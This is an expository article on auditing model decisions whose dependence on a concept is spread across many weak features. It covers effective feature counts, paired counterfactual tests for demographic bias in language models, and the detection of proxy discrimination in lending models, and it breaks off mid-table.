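# Attributing model decisions when influence is spread across many weak features

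## Dependence on a concept and influence spread over many features

In machine learning, attribution means assigning a model's output to the inputs or internal parts that produced it. A lender may want to know which facts about an applicant led a model to refuse a loan, and a developer may want to know why a chatbot agreed with a user who was wrong. Most attribution methods return a list of inputs or parts with a score for each. These lists are useful when a handful of entries account for the output, but they mislead when the output depends on something through hundreds of inputs or parts, because each score looks negligible even though their sum is large.

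An auditor usually starts from a property with a name. Does this hiring decision depend on the applicant's race? Does this answer depend on the opinion the user has just voiced? Such a property is a concept: something people can name and that an input, or a model's internal state, may carry. (Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, also allow for concepts that no human has words for. An auditor cannot very well ask about those.)

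### Presence, dependence and the features that carry it

People often conflate three claims about a concept and a model. The first is that the concept is present in the model, meaning that something inside the model differs between cases with the property and cases without it. The second is that the model's decision depends on the concept, so changing the property changes the output. The third is that the decision depends on the concept through particular features, which someone could identify or remove.

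Finding a concept in a model's internal values is weak evidence that the model's decisions depend on it. In the experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), simple classifiers reliably recovered a linguistic property from a network's internal values even when the network could not use that property for its task. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a representation may hold information by coincidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite similar evidence from human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it.

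Knowing that a model's decision depends on a concept gives researchers little information about where in the model to look. Hu and colleagues advise treating the unit of analysis (a neuron, an attention head, or a whole population of neurons) as a hypothesis, since the unit a method measures may be the wrong one. They cite the prefrontal cortex, where researchers can still identify an animal's task from the joint activity of many neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. Failing to find a single responsible neuron there would not show that the region lacks information about the task.

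Causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues brought from statistics to language models, distinguishes a concept's total effect on a decision from its indirect effects. The total effect is the change in the decision when someone changes the concept and lets everything downstream respond. In their example, a sentence begins "The nurse said that", and replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio of the model's probability for "he" to its probability for "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. The total effect is the size of that change. The indirect effect is the part that passes through a chosen feature, component or group of them. To measure it, the experimenter keeps the word "nurse", sets only the chosen part to the value it takes for "man", and sees how far the ratio moves. When influence is diffuse, the total effect is substantial but the indirect effect through any one feature is tiny.

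Fairness auditors encounter this problem with proxies, which are inputs that are statistically associated with a protected attribute and influence the decision. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) separates these two conditions. Calling zip code "a proxy for race in lending" describes an association between where people live and their race. Saying that a credit model "uses zip code as a proxy for race" is a claim about what drives the model's output. Tschantz adds that a model can also build a proxy from several inputs that each look innocent, and checking one input at a time is badly suited to finding it.

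### Inside the model

An audit needs to define a feature loosely, as any single unit that a method scores or edits, such as a column in a table of applicant data, a neuron, or a direction that an algorithm has found among a network's internal values. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that both predict a concept and causally matter to it, but an auditor who used that definition would be assuming what the audit is meant to test.

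The networks at issue are mostly transformers, the design behind current chatbots. At each word or piece of a word, a transformer holds long lists of numbers called activations. Every layer computes more numbers and adds them to a running total called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, while multi-layer perceptron blocks transform what a position already holds. Each of these is a component, a part that an experimenter can patch or remove. Since the residual stream is a sum, Barez and colleagues can write its state at any layer as the starting values plus one contribution from every attention module and every perceptron block so far. The sum doesn't have to be dominated by a few of these terms.

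Neurons, the individual units inside those blocks, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), one attempt to find better units, is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Its training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many features at once. To interpret a feature, researchers look for what the texts that activate it most have in common. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, used SAEs with 16,384 to 1,048,576 features for a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 numbers per position.

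A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read a concept from the activations. Its usual score is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with the concept above a random case without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. A probe gives evidence about whether the concept is present in the activations, but Barez and colleagues list causal relevance among the things that probing alone cannot establish.

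An attribution score assigns one feature a share of the model's output. Many methods compute this share by multiplying the feature's value, or its difference from a reference value, by the output's sensitivity to that feature. Ablation is a cruder method in which the experimenter removes a feature or component, by setting it to zero or to its average, and observes what changes. In activation patching, the replacement value comes from another run of the model, for instance on the same job application with a different name.

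Both kinds of intervention can work on groups. Barez and colleagues call a set of components necessary for a behaviour if ablating the set degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the set is set to reference values. Concept removal targets the concept itself by editing the activations so that a direction or subspace no longer distinguishes the concept's values.

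### A decision with 200 weak features

Suppose a model decides whom to invite to a job interview, and the concept is which of two groups an applicant belongs to. The model has 200 relevant features. Within each group, the features vary independently, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Membership of one group raises every feature by 0.1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight of 0.05 and adds the results to the logit, which a logistic function converts into a probability (a logit of 0 means 50%).

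Each feature therefore passes on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the logit, and all 200 together pass on 1.0. If an applicant's chance would otherwise be 50%, the concept raises it to about 50.1% through one feature alone and to 73% through all 200.

The concept is much easier to detect in the sum of these features than in any one of them. When a measurement follows a normal distribution in both groups, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the group means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012, *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*). A single feature has d = 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.53, which hardly anyone would investigate. In the equally weighted sum of all 200 features, the gaps add up to 20, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the number of features, to about 14.1. The sum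 therefore has d = 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84.

The same arithmetic sets the amount of data an auditor needs. For a comparison of two group means, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the number of cases per group as

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × 2/d²

where α is the tolerated rate of false alarms, 1−β is the power (the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, 80% by convention), and each z is the matching point on the normal curve. An auditor who tests 200 features one after another has to guard against flukes. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing α by the number of tests, which takes it from 0.05 to 0.00025. The two z values are then 3.66 and 0.84, and finding one given feature takes about 4,060 cases per group. The correction is only part of the bill. A single uncorrected test,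 on a feature picked beforehand, would still need about 1,570, because the shift is so small. Testing the sum takes about 8 (an exact t-test needs slightly more at such small sizes).

With 100 cases per group, an auditor who tests the features separately will find no significant feature in nearly three out of four audits. In the same data, the two groups are about ten standard errors apart on the sum.

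The figure of 8 holds only if the auditor knows the weights in advance. Without at least the signs, some features enter the sum with the wrong sign and cancel others, and learning the weights from labelled cases takes more cases. In this model, however, the sum multiplied by 0.05 is exactly what these features add to the logit, so an auditor who can see the logit already has a correctly weighted sum.

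These results also depend on the features being independent. If every pair of features correlates at just 0.05 within each group, the random variation averages out less. The AUROC of the sum falls to 0.62, and the test needs about 86 cases per group instead of 8. The concept still adds 1.0 to every affected applicant's logit, so its influence on the decision can stay the same even when the features separate the groups less well.

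If all 200 weights in the original, uncorrelated version are set to zero, the decision does not depend on the concept at all, even though a probe with the right weights would still reach 0.84 on the features. If half the weights are instead +0.05 and the other half −0.05, every feature contributes 0.005 in one direction or the other, and the total effect is zero.

In a second model, one feature accounts for the whole 1.0. The concept shifts that feature by 1.41 standard deviations, and the model gives it a weight of 0.71. The other 199 features don't shift and have zero weight. If this model has the same starting point as the original, the two models' logits have identical distributions in each group, so no one could tell the models apart from their decisions, however many they observed.

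| | 200 weak features | One strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the concept on the logit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability, starting from 50% | 73% | 73% |
| AUROC of the logit | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of the best single feature | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Cases per group to find one given carrier among 200 tests | about 4,060 | about 21 |

Any harm the dependence does to applicants is the same in both columns, but a search through single features would find the dependence more easily in one column than in the other.

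### The effective number of features

Most real models presumably sit somewhere between those two columns, and it is handy to have a number for where. A plain count of the features with a non-zero effect won't do, since in a trained network nearly everything has some effect, however slight. Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, faced the same difficulty with signals whose entries are never exactly zero, and proposed a ratio that stays stable when tiny entries change. Applied to effects, with eᵢ for the effect that passes through feature i, it reads

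effective number = (Σ|eᵢ|)² / Σeᵢ²

For the 200 weak features, the absolute effects sum to 1.0 and their squares sum to 200 × 0.005² = 0.005, so the effective number is 1/0.005 = 200. For the model with one strong feature, it is 1/1 = 1. The effective number never exceeds the number of non-zero effects, and the two are equal only when all the non-zero effects have the same size. Doubling every effect leaves the effective number unchanged.

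Other fields have long used related measures. *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (2026) mentions the effective number of assets in finance and Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure species diversity. In interpretability, the same ratio is called the participation ratio. Sarkar and Deka obtained a value of about 280 from the attribution scores of SAE features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using general text and without targeting a particular concept.

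The ratio gives more weight to large effects. Suppose one feature carries 0.5 and a hundred others carry 0.005 each. The total is again 1.0, and the weak features contribute half of it, but the effective number is only about 4. An auditor who read that as "four features matter" and removed the top four would leave nearly half the influence in place. Reporting the largest few features' share of the total alongside the ratio helps prevent this misreading.

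The effective number also depends on the choice of coordinates, because the sum of the 200 features is itself a single direction. It relies on the features' effects being additive, which they may not be when features interact.

A high ratio is not evidence that the decision depends on the concept. The model with half its weights reversed has the maximum ratio of 200 but a total effect of zero. Estimation error can also produce a high ratio. If the concept has no effect and an auditor's 200 estimates are pure noise of the same typical size, the ratio is about 2/π of the count, or roughly 127, which could be mistaken for diffuse influence. The auditor therefore has to establish the total effect on the decision itself before asking how many features share it.

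## Testing whether the concept changes the decision

An auditor can start by measuring the total effect, because this doesn't require knowing how the influence is distributed. Changing the concept and observing the decision gives the same result for the interview model with 200 weak features as for the one with a single strong feature, so the test can't miss an influence merely because many features share it. Reading the model's stated reasons can't replace this test, since models in one hiring experiment favoured applicants by race and gender without mentioning either.

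To test whether a concept changes the decision, the auditor usually runs the model on an input and a copy that differs only in the cue for that concept.

### Building the pairs

The auditor first decides which cue to change, from what to what, on which inputs, and which outcome to measure. "Is the model biased by gender?" is too vague to test, so the auditor might instead ask, "How much does the invitation rate change when these women's applications become men's?"

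An auditor who swaps the gender in each application has to account for the direction of the swap. If half the applications come from men, a preference for men will lower half the scores and raise the other half, so the average change will be about zero. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by coding a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1, then regressing the change in the model's output on that code.

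Editing only the cue is easy when the cue is a separate sentence, but harder when it runs through the whole text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline for the harder case. A language model edits the cue, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged, including awkward phrasing, and it may declare the edit infeasible. A second model judges the result. A failed rewrite gets one correction and a second judgement, and the pipeline discards it if it fails again. This may bias the sample towards inputs where the cue was easy to change, so an auditor should report how many inputs dropped out.

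Everything else about the two runs has to match too, including the instructions, answer options and sampling settings. It also helps to check that the model detects the edit. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 100 clinical vignettes and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for one Llama model and 96% for a larger one. Without this check, a null result on the real decision could mean that the model didn't detect the edit.

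### Neutral edits

Language models often change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions in which gender was clinically irrelevant and swapped the patient's gender. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time, which looks like bias until one sees their comparison. When they paraphrased a single sentence instead, the same model changed 14.1% of its answers. A 70-billion-parameter model was steadier, and there the gap between gender swaps (7.4%) and paraphrases (6.0%) was statistically detectable, though small. (Chance changes also contaminate research on sycophancy, where a changed answer can pass for deference to the user.)

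A neutral edit has to alter about as much text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of paraphrased text from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. Rerunning the identical prompt is too weak a control. Of the 24 combinations of edit, task and model they tested, 14 showed more change than reruns did, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the paraphrase baseline. They also reanalysed MedPerturb, a medical benchmark whose creators had reported sensitivity to gender and style. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed an effect, all for colourful language and none for gender.

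These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. The reanalysis had only 100 vignettes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a clinical text can change its meaning, which would inflate the baseline.

Flip rates also ignore direction. Suppose paraphrasing flips 15% of hiring decisions, half from yes to no and half from no to yes. Changing a man's name to a woman's also flips 15%, but 9% go from yes to no and 6% from no to yes, which lowers the share of yes decisions by 3 percentage points. An auditor would therefore subtract the net change under the neutral edit from the net change under the targeted one.

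Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that a flip rate can miss a concept's effect on a model's output. They asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a highly statistically significant effect. The log-odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

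Each model needs its own baseline flip rate. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) estimated a baseline of about 5% from 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. Across 11 models, swapping names and other demographic details flipped decisions no more often than that in any of the ten decision areas tested, whereas changing an analyst's credentials flipped 22.6% of investment recommendations. But three of the models flipped on little more than 1% of all swaps. Their noise is presumably far below 5%, so a real effect of 3% in any of them would have been mistaken for noise.

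Basu and Chakraborty also compare each swap with 20 random word substitutions, and require a "win rate" above 55%. By their formula, only a flipped decision can count as a win, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. None of the flip rates they report by model or by decision area is close to 55%.

### The estimate and the number of pairs

Call b the number of pairs in which only the original gets a yes, and c the number in which only the edited copy does. With n pairs, the net difference is (b − c)/n, and an approximate 95% interval is

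(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If 1,000 pairs include 65 that differ in one direction and 35 that differ in the other, the net difference is 3.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.0 to 5.0. The 900 pairs that agree carry no information about which version the model favours. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no outcomes.

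For planning, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of pairs as

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × σ²/δ²

where δ is the net difference to detect and σ² is the variance of the difference within pairs. For yes/no decisions, σ² is the share of pairs that disagree, minus δ². Suppose 10% of pairs get different decisions and the auditor wants to detect a net difference of 3 points, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Then σ² is 0.0991, the squared z term is 7.85, and n comes to about 865. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 870.

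Without pairing, σ² becomes the sum of the variances in two separate groups, which is about 0.5 when the model says yes about half the time. The auditor then needs about 4,360 cases in each group, or 8,720 model runs, compared with 1,740 with pairing. Pairing saves so many runs because comparing each applicant with themselves removes the differences between applicants. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) makes the same point about comparing two classifiers, where power rises with their rate of agreement as well as with sample size and effect size.

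Detecting a small effect still takes many pairs, about 7,840 for a net difference of 1 point at the same 10% disagreement. Fewer pairs may be enough if the auditor can read the model's probabilities, because a shift from 95% to 85% then counts even though the decision stays the same. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on probabilities reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. Where a model's answers vary from run to run, sampling several answers per version can also help, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for predicting how much.

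Kotawala describes an easy mistake with standard power calculators. Several return a sample size for unpaired groups, which users may try to adjust for paired data by multiplying by one minus the correlation within pairs. For three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives about half the right sample size (515 instead of 1,028 in the worked example).

Another mistake is to count comparisons as independent when they aren't. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), an audit of a search system, crosses 120 pairs of names with 14 profile templates and a set of queries to get 55,440 tests. If one template is unusual, it affects thousands of those tests. An interval calculated as if all the tests were independent will be far too narrow, so the auditor should calculate it with whole templates as the units.

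A non-significant result means little unless we know how small an effect the test could have detected. In one comparison from *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, 35 of 200 pairs disagreed, 18 one way and 17 the other. A test of that size has 80% power only for differences of 8.3 points or more. A hiring audit with the same counts could easily miss a 5-point penalty.

### Effects that cancel across applicants

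An average effect near zero can hide many individual changes. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for making harmless edits to text, reports that swapping easily confused words barely changed the accuracy of any tested model, even though it changed around fifty of each model's answers. About as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The same thing can happen with a protected attribute. A model might raise the invitation rate for women by 5 points in nursing and lower it by 5 points in engineering. If both jobs receive the same number of applications, the average effect is zero. Individual women still gain or lose interviews because of their gender, unlike in the earlier model with half its weights reversed, where the positive and negative contributions cancel within every applicant and no decision changes.

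A flip rate well above the neutral baseline is a warning sign of this. To confirm it, the auditor estimates the net difference separately in each subgroup, ideally using subgroups chosen before seeing the results. If 10% of pairs disagree in each job, detecting the 5-point effects takes about 370 pairs per job, after a Bonferroni correction for the two tests. Testing dozens of subgroups requires a stricter correction and more data, and can still miss a relevant subgroup that nobody thought to check.

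### What a changed name varies

Changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" changes the likely race of the applicant. It may also change the class or age that the name suggests, how often the name appeared in the model's training text, and how many pieces the model splits it into. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* therefore includes swaps between names from the same group and between names of similar frequency. It also replaces names with invented words, and swaps adjectives or universities while keeping the name. If swapping two white-sounding names changes the result as much as swapping a white-sounding name for a Black-sounding one, race poorly explains the change. None of these controls is perfect. For example, universities have social associations of their own, and an invented word removes the recognisable name.

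A more basic objection is that no one can change a person's race while leaving the rest of the person the same, and better controls don't answer it. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the usual test treats race as a detachable label on otherwise identical candidates. If race is a social position created by a history of slavery, segregation and unequal opportunity, its markers affect what everything else about a candidate means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend this argument to perceptions of race. A prosecutor who perceives a defendant as Black may, in the same act, form beliefs about the defendant's income or criminal record. A researcher who holds those beliefs fixed may be removing part of what the study is meant to examine. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann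 conclude that tests of discrimination need an explicit account of what race is and of what fair treatment requires, not that such tests are impossible.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept for the sake of argument that names, schools and work histories partly constitute race. They see a problem in putting race and its constituents in a single causal model. Such a model requires being able to intervene on each variable separately, but nobody can change a thing from red to blue while leaving it crimson. They propose two models instead, a lower-level one containing the constituents and a higher-level one containing race. An alignment between the models specifies which combinations of constituents count as which race.

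Their illustration is a bird trained to peck at anything red. One model describes the exact shade and the other only the broad colour, with crimson and scarlet both aligned to red. The alignment is causally consistent if an intervention has the same result at either level. Changing crimson to cyan stops the pecking, and so does changing red to blue. For a hiring audit, consistency would justify the equation

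P(callback | do(race₁)) − P(callback | do(race₂)) = P(callback | do(résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(résumé₂))

where "do" means setting something by intervention, and the two résumés differ only in the name. Changing the name is then one way of changing race, just as changing crimson to cyan is one way of changing red to blue.

This removes the logical obstacle but requires the alignment to be at least roughly consistent, and whether it is consistent is largely an empirical question. Mossé and colleagues point out that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, both change the applicant's likely race but may have different effects. If the effects differ widely, there is no single effect of race to report. They add that the edited résumés might describe few real people, so someone has to argue that the comparison matters morally.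 Concluding that there is no discrimination is even harder, because the audit would have to cover every comparison that matters.

The dispute affects how an auditor of a model can word the conclusion. Despite the objection, the auditor can still say, "Changing this name on these applications lowered the invitation rate by 3 points." If "Jamal" also leads the model to weigh a gap in employment more heavily, the edit caused that too, so it is part of the total effect. Concluding that "the model discriminates by race" requires the further assumptions that Mossé and colleagues set out. Testing several cues for race separately would show whether their effects agree.

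### When either of two attributes is enough

A paired test also requires the auditor to have thought of the right concept. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that tries to automate this step for vision models. SAIA proposes attributes that an image classifier might rely on, generates or edits images to test them, and settles on a description of what the classifier relies on. It then predicts which of 20 new images will score high and which low. If the predictions separate the scores poorly, it starts another round, up to ten in total.

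Li and colleagues built their test systems to rely on chosen attributes, so they knew the right answers in advance. Each system combined an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when a chosen attribute is missing. Ten of the systems relied on two attributes. Five of these gave a full score only when both were present, such as a bench detector that required the bench to be wooden and on a beach. In the other five, either attribute was enough for a full score.

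| Bench in the image | Score if both are required | Score if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither wooden nor on a beach | low | low |
| Wooden only | low | high |
| On a beach only | low | high |
| Wooden and on a beach | high | high |

SAIA found both attributes in four of the five systems that required both, and in one of the five where either was enough. With so few systems, a gap this large would arise by chance about 20% of the time. Newer models might well do better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There are still good reasons to expect the gap.

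Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. A made-up example shows why it might. Suppose SAIA guesses that the detector scores wooden benches high, and tests this on ten images with wooden benches and ten without. One image in each group shows a beach. If either attribute is enough for a high score, the guess is wrong only about the beach image without a wooden bench. It predicts 19 of 20 images correctly and seems complete. If both attributes are required, nine of the ten wooden benches score low, so the guess is right for only 11 of 20 images and SAIA has to keep looking.

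Early stopping doesn't fully explain the failures, though, because SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five either-is-enough systems. High-scoring images in these systems are confusing because they may share neither attribute. For the bench detector, some show wooden benches and others show beaches, and SAIA settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Removing attributes one at a time doesn't help much either. If a wooden bench is on a beach, removing either the wood or the beach leaves the score high because the other attribute is still there. When both attributes are required, removing either one lowers the score.

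The same redundancy can cause a paired test of a hiring model to miss an effect. An application may signal race through the applicant's name and through membership of a Black students' association. If either signal alone is enough to sway the model, changing only the name will leave the decision unchanged. An auditor should therefore change all the known signals together first, and test them separately only after finding an effect.

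## Auditing decisions that reach a protected attribute through many proxies

Many lending and insurance models use a table with one named column per input, such as income, postcode or years in a job, and their developers leave out race or gender. An auditor running a paired test then has no race or gender entry to change. Adding a gender column and flipping every entry would not change any decisions, because the model doesn't use that column.

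Researchers call this design fairness through unawareness. As *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) explains, it generally doesn't prevent discrimination, because other inputs can encode group membership. The encoding is often redundant, a point Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021) make in their Stanford teaching slides: many columns correlate with the attribute at once. (Language models have the same opening when a résumé names a college that hints at the applicant's race.)

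### Fifty weak proxies

Suppose a lender's model has 50 inputs, and applicants are split evenly between groups A and B. Group B averages 0.2 higher than group A on every input, and within each group the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The model adds up the inputs and approves anyone whose total is above the midpoint between the two groups' average totals.

Each of the 50 inputs has a correlation of about 0.1 with group membership and an AUROC of 0.56, so a reviewer who flags inputs with an AUROC above 0.6 will flag none of them. But their total has an AUROC of 0.84, and the model approves 24% of group A and 76% of group B. Deleting any five inputs only lowers the AUROC to 0.83 and changes the approval rates to 25% and 75%.

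A more sensitive test of single inputs doesn't solve this. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) shows that common measures of association can miss a proxy that reveals membership for only a few people, because they average over the whole population. It proposes checking ten regions separately, which helps with rare, strong proxies. In its synthetic trials, where 20% of people belonged to the group, the threshold was a membership probability of 0.826, or 19 times the baseline odds. In the lender's data, even the top tenth of an input multiplies the odds by only about 1.4.

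The auditor could instead train a classifier to predict the group from all 50 inputs together. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a score of this kind, called sAUC, detected artificial proxies of increasing strength. But like a probe, the classifier shows that the inputs contain information about the group, not that the lender's model uses it. For example, a model that adds 25 of the inputs and subtracts the other 25 approves 50% of each group. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) makes the same distinction for insurance, where predicting the attribute from the inputs shows that proxy discrimination is possible but doesn't measure how much of it occurs in a given pricing model.

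A joint test therefore has to examine the combination that the model itself computes. It should show that this combination differs between the groups and that decisions change when the combination does.

One way to test both is to move all the inputs together. *FlipTest* (2019) does this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one group's distribution into another's with as little movement as possible. For the lender, the method adds 0.2 to every input of every applicant in group A. This turns 52% of group A's decisions from refusals into approvals, whereas adding 0.2 to a single input changes fewer than 1%. In the version that subtracts half the inputs, moving all of them changes nothing. The shifted applicant is only a statistical counterpart, and the method does not establish what the real applicant's income or job history would have been as a member of group B.

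### Removing an attribute's traces from the other inputs

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes an input's direct influence from its indirect influence. An auditor measures direct influence by replacing the input's own column with noise and checking how much the model's performance drops. Indirect influence reaches the model through other columns, as in redlining, where lenders excluded race from their decisions but used zip codes.

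They show the difference with artificial data in which three columns carry the same information: a row number, twice that number, and its negative. They trained models on these data, including a decision tree (a sequence of yes/no questions about the inputs) and a support vector machine (which weighs the inputs together). For these two models, the table gives the share of decisions that stayed the same under an earlier randomisation method and under the new one.

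| Column | Tree, randomised | Tree, traces removed | Support vector machine, randomised | Support vector machine, traces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row number | 50% | 50% | 87% | 50% |
| Twice the number | 100% | 53% | 87% | 50% |
| Negative | 100% | 53% | 88% | 50% |

The tree uses only the first column, so randomising the others doesn't affect its predictions. The support vector machine spreads its reliance over all three, and randomising any one makes that column look fairly unimportant. Removing the shared information from every column leaves both models performing at about chance.

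To remove a protected attribute's traces, Adler and colleagues alter each of the other columns in turn. For a numerical column and two groups, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Find each person's percentile within their own group.
2. Look up the value at that percentile in both groups.
3. Replace the person's value with the midpoint of the two.

With more than two groups, the auditor uses the median instead of the midpoint. People keep their rank within their group, and the column's distribution becomes the same in every group. The auditor then runs the original model on the altered data, without retraining it, and records the drop in accuracy. If the model was already inaccurate, the number of its decisions that change is a better measure. The auditor needs to know everyone's group to do this, even though the model doesn't need it as an input.

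The procedure works even if no single input looks suspicious. For the lender, it adds 0.1 to every input in group A and subtracts 0.1 from every input in group B. Both approval rates become 50%, and 26% of all decisions change.

The scores don't add up to a total, because information shared by several inputs counts towards each one's score. In census data on 48,842 people, education appeared twice, once as a category and once as a number. Removing the traces of either version left 65% of a decision tree's predictions unchanged. With the randomisation method, 98% of predictions were unchanged for one version and 92% for the other.

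Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't guarantee the removal of all influence, because it treats one column at a time. For example, two yes/no columns could always match in group A and always differ in group B, with half the answers "yes" in each column and group. The procedure wouldn't change either column, but together they reveal the group perfectly. An auditor can check for leftover information about the group by training a classifier to predict the group from the altered data. Adler and colleagues consider the removal successful if no classifier can get its balanced error rate (the average of its error rates in the groups) below a chosen level. For two groups, a level of 50% means complete removal.

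### Proxy use as association plus influence

Adler and colleagues' method scores the attribute but doesn't locate the part of the model that carries it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search for that part, which requires access to the model's code. They treat the model as a program and look for an intermediate result P that meets two conditions.

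First, P must be associated with the protected attribute Z. Their measure is

association = 1 − [H(P|Z) + H(Z|P)] / H(P,Z)

where H(P,Z) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the two together, and H(P|Z) is the uncertainty about P that remains once Z is known. The measure is 0 if P and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Second, P must influence the decision. To measure this, the auditor picks two people at random, keeps everything about the first, and substitutes the second person's value of P. The influence is the probability that the decision changes. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

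Datta and colleagues examine intermediate results because the final decision can hide a proxy. They imagine a bank that uses zip codes to favour white applicants, then removes the association between race and loan offers by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. The calculation based on zip code is still associated with race and still affects who gets an offer.

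In a real case involving promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven, the association with race was 0.044 for the whole promotion rule, but 0.051 and 0.060 for its branches for lieutenants and captains. With so few candidates, differences this small would be weak evidence by themselves. Datta and colleagues let the user set the thresholds and leave people to judge which proxies are acceptable. For instance, joblessness was associated with gender in their credit data, but a lender might be able to justify using it.

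Their search examines single expressions in the program, and they acknowledge that it can miss many different proxies that are each weak but strong together. Their software can regroup the terms of a sum, but 50 terms have more than 10¹⁵ possible subsets, too many to check one by one.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, avoid checking the subsets one by one. If a linear model's score is Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, they define a component as

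P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

so a component can include any fraction of each term. Its association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is Var(P)/Var(Ŷ). An optimisation program then looks for the most influential component whose association reaches ε. The exact version can be hard to solve. A faster approximation may raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing, the model has no proxy at those thresholds.

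Yeom and colleagues recommend against setting either threshold much above 0.05. An association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. The following results apply these thresholds to the lender's total.

| Part of the total | Association | Influence | Proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 0.010 | 0.013 | no |
| Any five inputs | 0.048 | 0.070 | no |
| Any six inputs | 0.057 | 0.085 | yes |
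| All 50 inputs | 0.333 | 1.000 | yes |

They also tried the method on a model they had trained to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs. The protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white shares of the population. One component, which drew on 58 inputs, had an association of 0.85 with this attribute and an influence of 0.34. The strongest association for any single input was 0.73. The inputs therefore form a stronger proxy together, but any sensible check of single inputs would also have detected a proxy, so this isn't a real-world example of a model whose inputs all seem unrelated to the protected attribute.

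Another component of the crime model had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. Its variance could be 14.5 times the model output's because the other inputs cancelled most of it. The same cancellation happens on a smaller scale in the lender's model when it subtracts half its inputs. The 25 added inputs form a component with an association of 0.20 and an influence of 0.63, so the model has proxy use by this definition, even though its scores have the same distribution in both groups.

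### Competing definitions of use

Whether such a model "uses" a proxy depends on the definition. Tschantz finds four in earlier work or by extending it.

| Definition | A model uses a proxy if |
|---|---|
| Potential use | it receives the proxy, or something the proxy causes, as an input |
| Deterministic influence | changing only the proxy can change the output, with any random draws held fixed |
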